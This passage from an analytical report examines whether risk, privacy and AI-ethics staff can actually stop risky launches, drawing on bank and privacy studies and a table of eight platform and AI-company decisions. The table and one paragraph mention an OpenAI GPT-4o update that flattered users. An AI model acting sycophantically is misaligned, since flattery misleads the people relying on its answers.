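Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether the chief risk officer's reporting line affected how banks performed during the crisis. Banks whose officer reported to the board of directors had better share returns and profitability than other banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Neither a seat for the officer on the executive board nor a risk committee made a significant difference to share returns.

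This weakly supports the European rule that lets a platform's head of compliance go directly to the board. Of the 85 banks with the necessary data, seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a few unusual banks could have produced the whole result. A bank's share price is also a very indirect measure of whether its risk officer could say no.

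### Laws, and the people they don't reach

In 2018 Congress relaxed the oversight of some large American banks. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) studied bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020 and found that risk rose at the large ones that benefited from the change. Their profits and market value also rose, and they spent less on compliance. Because Congress made the change, it is harder to argue that cautious banks had chosen stricter rules for themselves. But the study is about outside supervision, which may have restrained these banks directly without giving their own risk officers any more power.

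Research on corporate privacy offices looks more closely at influence inside companies. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the law professor Kenneth Bamberger and the information scholar Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom peers had named as leaders in the field. They later extended the work to five countries and almost 100 interviews. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, they report the surprising finding that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, which have very different laws.

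According to the publisher's summary of their book *Privacy on the Ground*, the two countries both had ambiguous regulation. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, tended to develop compliance procedures instead. A plausible explanation is that a company can give a detailed checklist to almost anyone, but needs an expert to work out what would satisfy a vague rule, and the expert can't do that without being involved in the company's decisions.

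Ari Waldman, who later wrote with Citron about trust and safety turning into paperwork, interviewed engineers and lawyers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). He found that the privacy officers' ideas often hadn't reached them. Many engineers thought privacy meant encryption or giving users notice, and few could remember a one-on-one meeting with a lawyer or privacy specialist about their work. Because these engineers designed the products, the products reflected their narrower idea of privacy.

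Bamberger and Mulligan told the privacy scholar Solove that they had interviewed engineers as well as privacy officers at the same firms. But they had looked for admired officers, so their firms were probably better than average. Waldman called his results preliminary and partial. An officer can have the chief executive's attention and still never meet the people who write the code, so both accounts could easily be right.

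Waldman's later work is more pessimistic. *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. In the chapter *Designing Data-Extractive Technologies*, he argues that companies got even employees who considered themselves privacy advocates to help collect more data. If so, hiring people who care about safety won't be enough.

The two studies disagree less about the law than they seem to. Waldman blames lax American rules for part of the problem, but he also found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their designs. A vague rule can still be strong, as when the FTC made broad demands on Facebook and backed them with a very large fine. That combination might give a privacy officer more influence than either a precise checklist or a vague law that nobody enforces, though neither study tested this.

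Studying privacy engineers could also help test whether a team needs its own engineers. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 American privacy engineers and found that their duties and place in the organization vary a lot. A researcher could compare companies that put these engineers in a central privacy office with companies that put them in product teams, and count the design changes the engineers bring about in each.

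### Persuasion without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Some belonged to trust and safety or civic integrity teams, which makes the evidence relevant here, but the sample is small and self-selected. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

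Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics workers, but they had deadlines. One former ethics worker said that at times "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when its concerns threatened to hold up a launch. Without authority, the ethics workers relied on tact. They found out who had influence in a product team and made sure that person was in the room. One worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help make a better product. This sometimes worked, but whether a problem got fixed depended on personalities. Frequent reorganizations also broke up relationships, and one intern's team had three bosses in three months.

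In the interviews, when ethics workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. The engineers seem to have been willing to meet a threshold if someone had set one. But the ethics workers had to meet a very demanding standard of proof. One described trying to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw evidence strong enough to prove it.

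Several interviewees thought leaders should require ethics reviews early in development, and one said leaders needed to give ethics staff the authority to order changes before launch. Another started his company's work on AI ethics and then quit, expecting to find a problem just before or after a launch and have to act as the whistleblower without protection. These interviewees can describe what they lacked, but they can't know whether it would have been enough to stop a launch.

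A director at a large company, who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because launches already had reviews and metrics, and fairness issues rarely came up. But academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Eight decisions compared

The table scores eight decisions from platforms and AI companies against the seven features. "Yes" means public evidence shows the feature applied to the decision, "part" means it applied incompletely or only on paper, and "no" means it was absent. A question mark means there isn't enough public evidence to tell. "Reversed" means the company had such a rule, but it protected revenue. A recent incident is a publicized failure or outcry at the same company, over the same kind of risk, in the three months before the decision.

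| Decision | Outside reporting line | Legal duty | Written threshold | Approval by default | Own engineers | Recorded overrides | Recent incident | Authority exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter opens Spaces, 2021 | ? | No | ? | ? | ? | ? | No | Consulted at most |
| Twitter sells blue checks, 2022 | ? | Part | ? | Part | ? | ? | No | Consulted |
| Microsoft postpones Recall, 2024 | Part | ? | Part | Part | ? | Part | Yes | Delay, holder unknown |
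| OpenAI releases the sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ? | ? | No | ? | ? | ? | No | Consulted |
| Meta spares most of the rule-breaking Chinese ad accounts, May 2025 | ? | ? | Reversed | Reversed | ? | ? | ? | Consulted |
| Anthropic limits its Chrome agent to a pilot, August 2025 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | No | Conditions, holder unknown |
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Delay and conditions, holder unknown |
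| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Refusal, holder unknown |

Of the 56 scores, 35 are question marks. Nobody outside these companies seems to know whether the safety staff had their own engineers in any of the eight cases. In the four cases where a company held something back, it's also unclear who had the power to insist on it. The last column therefore shows how far a company restrained itself, which isn't the same as how much power its safety staff had.

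A recent incident is the feature most clearly associated with restraint. Three of the four restrained releases followed one, and none of the other four decisions clearly did. If three incidents were assigned at random among the eight decisions, all three would precede restrained releases about one time in 14 (4 ÷ 56). This figure overstates the evidence, because OpenAI made two of those three decisions within two months of each other, after the same summer of break-ins.

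OpenAI had a written threshold for GPT-6 Astra and none for sycophancy in GPT-4o, and it restrained only Astra. But the applicable law and the company's recent history also differed, and a model that may be able to carry out catastrophic cyberattacks is more alarming than one that flatters people. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently.

Twitter's two launches show the risk of simply counting features. A partial legal duty and an established review applied to the blue checks, but neither clearly applied to the lack of moderation in Spaces. Twitter launched the blue checks anyway, under a new owner who was prepared to skip the review.

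The two Meta entries marked "reversed" show why it matters which side a rule favors. Meta capped the revenue that enforcement could cost, though the company says this was not a hard limit, and enforcement staff sought approval from the growth side. Both would have counted in favor of safety in a survey that covered only whether Meta had thresholds and approvals.

### Quiet vetoes, and executives who already cared

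Most successful objections never become public. In a hypothetical year, a company's reviewers examine 1,000 launches and object to 50. They stop 40 and fail to stop ten, one of which becomes a scandal. Outsiders learn only about that dispute, even though the reviewers won 40 of the 50. The eight decisions in the table became public through a similar process, and a company like Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year.

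The platform cases and the AI cases also became public in different ways. Most of what outsiders know about Spaces, the blue checks and the Chinese ad accounts came from leaks, testimony and anonymous employees. Anthropic announced its own pilot, and OpenAI itself explained the decisions about both Astra models. Because people leak embarrassing decisions and companies prefer to publicize responsible ones, this difference alone could make AI companies look more careful than platforms, even if their safety staff had no more power than the platforms' staff.

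An executive who already worries about safety will probably both appoint a senior safety officer and delay dangerous products. Having a senior safety officer would then go together with delayed launches even if the officer had no influence.

Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this problem by looking at how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most had weaker controls than other banks over the following decade and didn't improve any faster, which is hard to explain if banks learn from bad experiences. A bank's attitude to risk therefore seems to last for years, and it probably affects both its controls and its losses.

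To get around this, they predicted each bank's later index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, which a change in the bank's own attitude couldn't easily have affected. A higher predicted index still went with lower tail risk, so a change in attitude is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They still think both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to separate. Eight launches are too few to separate them.

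The 1998 result is also evidence against the idea that an incident strengthens the safety staff of the company responsible. Controls improved across the industry from 2000 on, although a banking law passed in 1999 may have contributed. An incident may improve safety at a company's competitors as much as at the company itself. Anthropic, for example, found its own break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

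A technology company could provide a better test when its rules change for reasons unrelated to its executives' attitudes. Meta automated most of its risk reviews in 2025 but left decisions about European products with its headquarters in Ireland. Someone with access to the records could compare how often reviewers delayed launches in Europe and elsewhere, before and after the change. The lists of privacy decisions that Meta must compile under the FTC's order might supply some of the data, if the FTC asked for them.

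### Which features have support from more than one field

Of these features, a legal duty has the broadest evidence behind it. Risk rose at banks after Congress relaxed their oversight, the most heavily regulated companies Waldman studied were better at privacy, and Meta kept its European decisions separate when it automated reviews elsewhere. But none of these findings is a count of blocked launches, and the example of the French and Spanish privacy offices suggests that a very detailed duty may produce mostly paperwork.

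Evidence from several fields also supports seniority and access to top leaders. Both bank studies suggest that these matter, and the ethics workers said their biggest problem was a lack of backing from leaders. The evidence is stronger for having a powerful officer whom the board listens to than for any particular reporting line. The most direct test of reporting lines depends on seven banks.

Launches need approval by default under Microsoft's security rules, as they did under Meta's old reviews. This gives reviewers power partly by definition, since a product that needs someone's signature has to wait for it. But that power depends on executives respecting the rule when they badly want to launch. The only clear test of this in the table is the launch of the blue checks, when Musk did not respect it.

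The evidence for written thresholds is mostly anecdotal, and comes from GPT-6 Astra and a few engineers who wanted to know what score to aim for. Anecdotes about whether a team needs its own engineers conflict. Zoom's safety team borrowed engineers and got its tools built, while Facebook's Civic Integrity team had its own but struggled to launch what they built. Having engineers probably helps a team build protections, but it doesn't give the team a say over what other people build.

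Recorded overrides have the least evidence behind them. Microsoft's rules and the FTC's order both require some version of them, but no study or public case described here shows that having to write down a reason changed an executive's mind. They are still worth requiring because they take little effort, and because a complete log of refusals and overrides would let someone count the vetoes that never become public.
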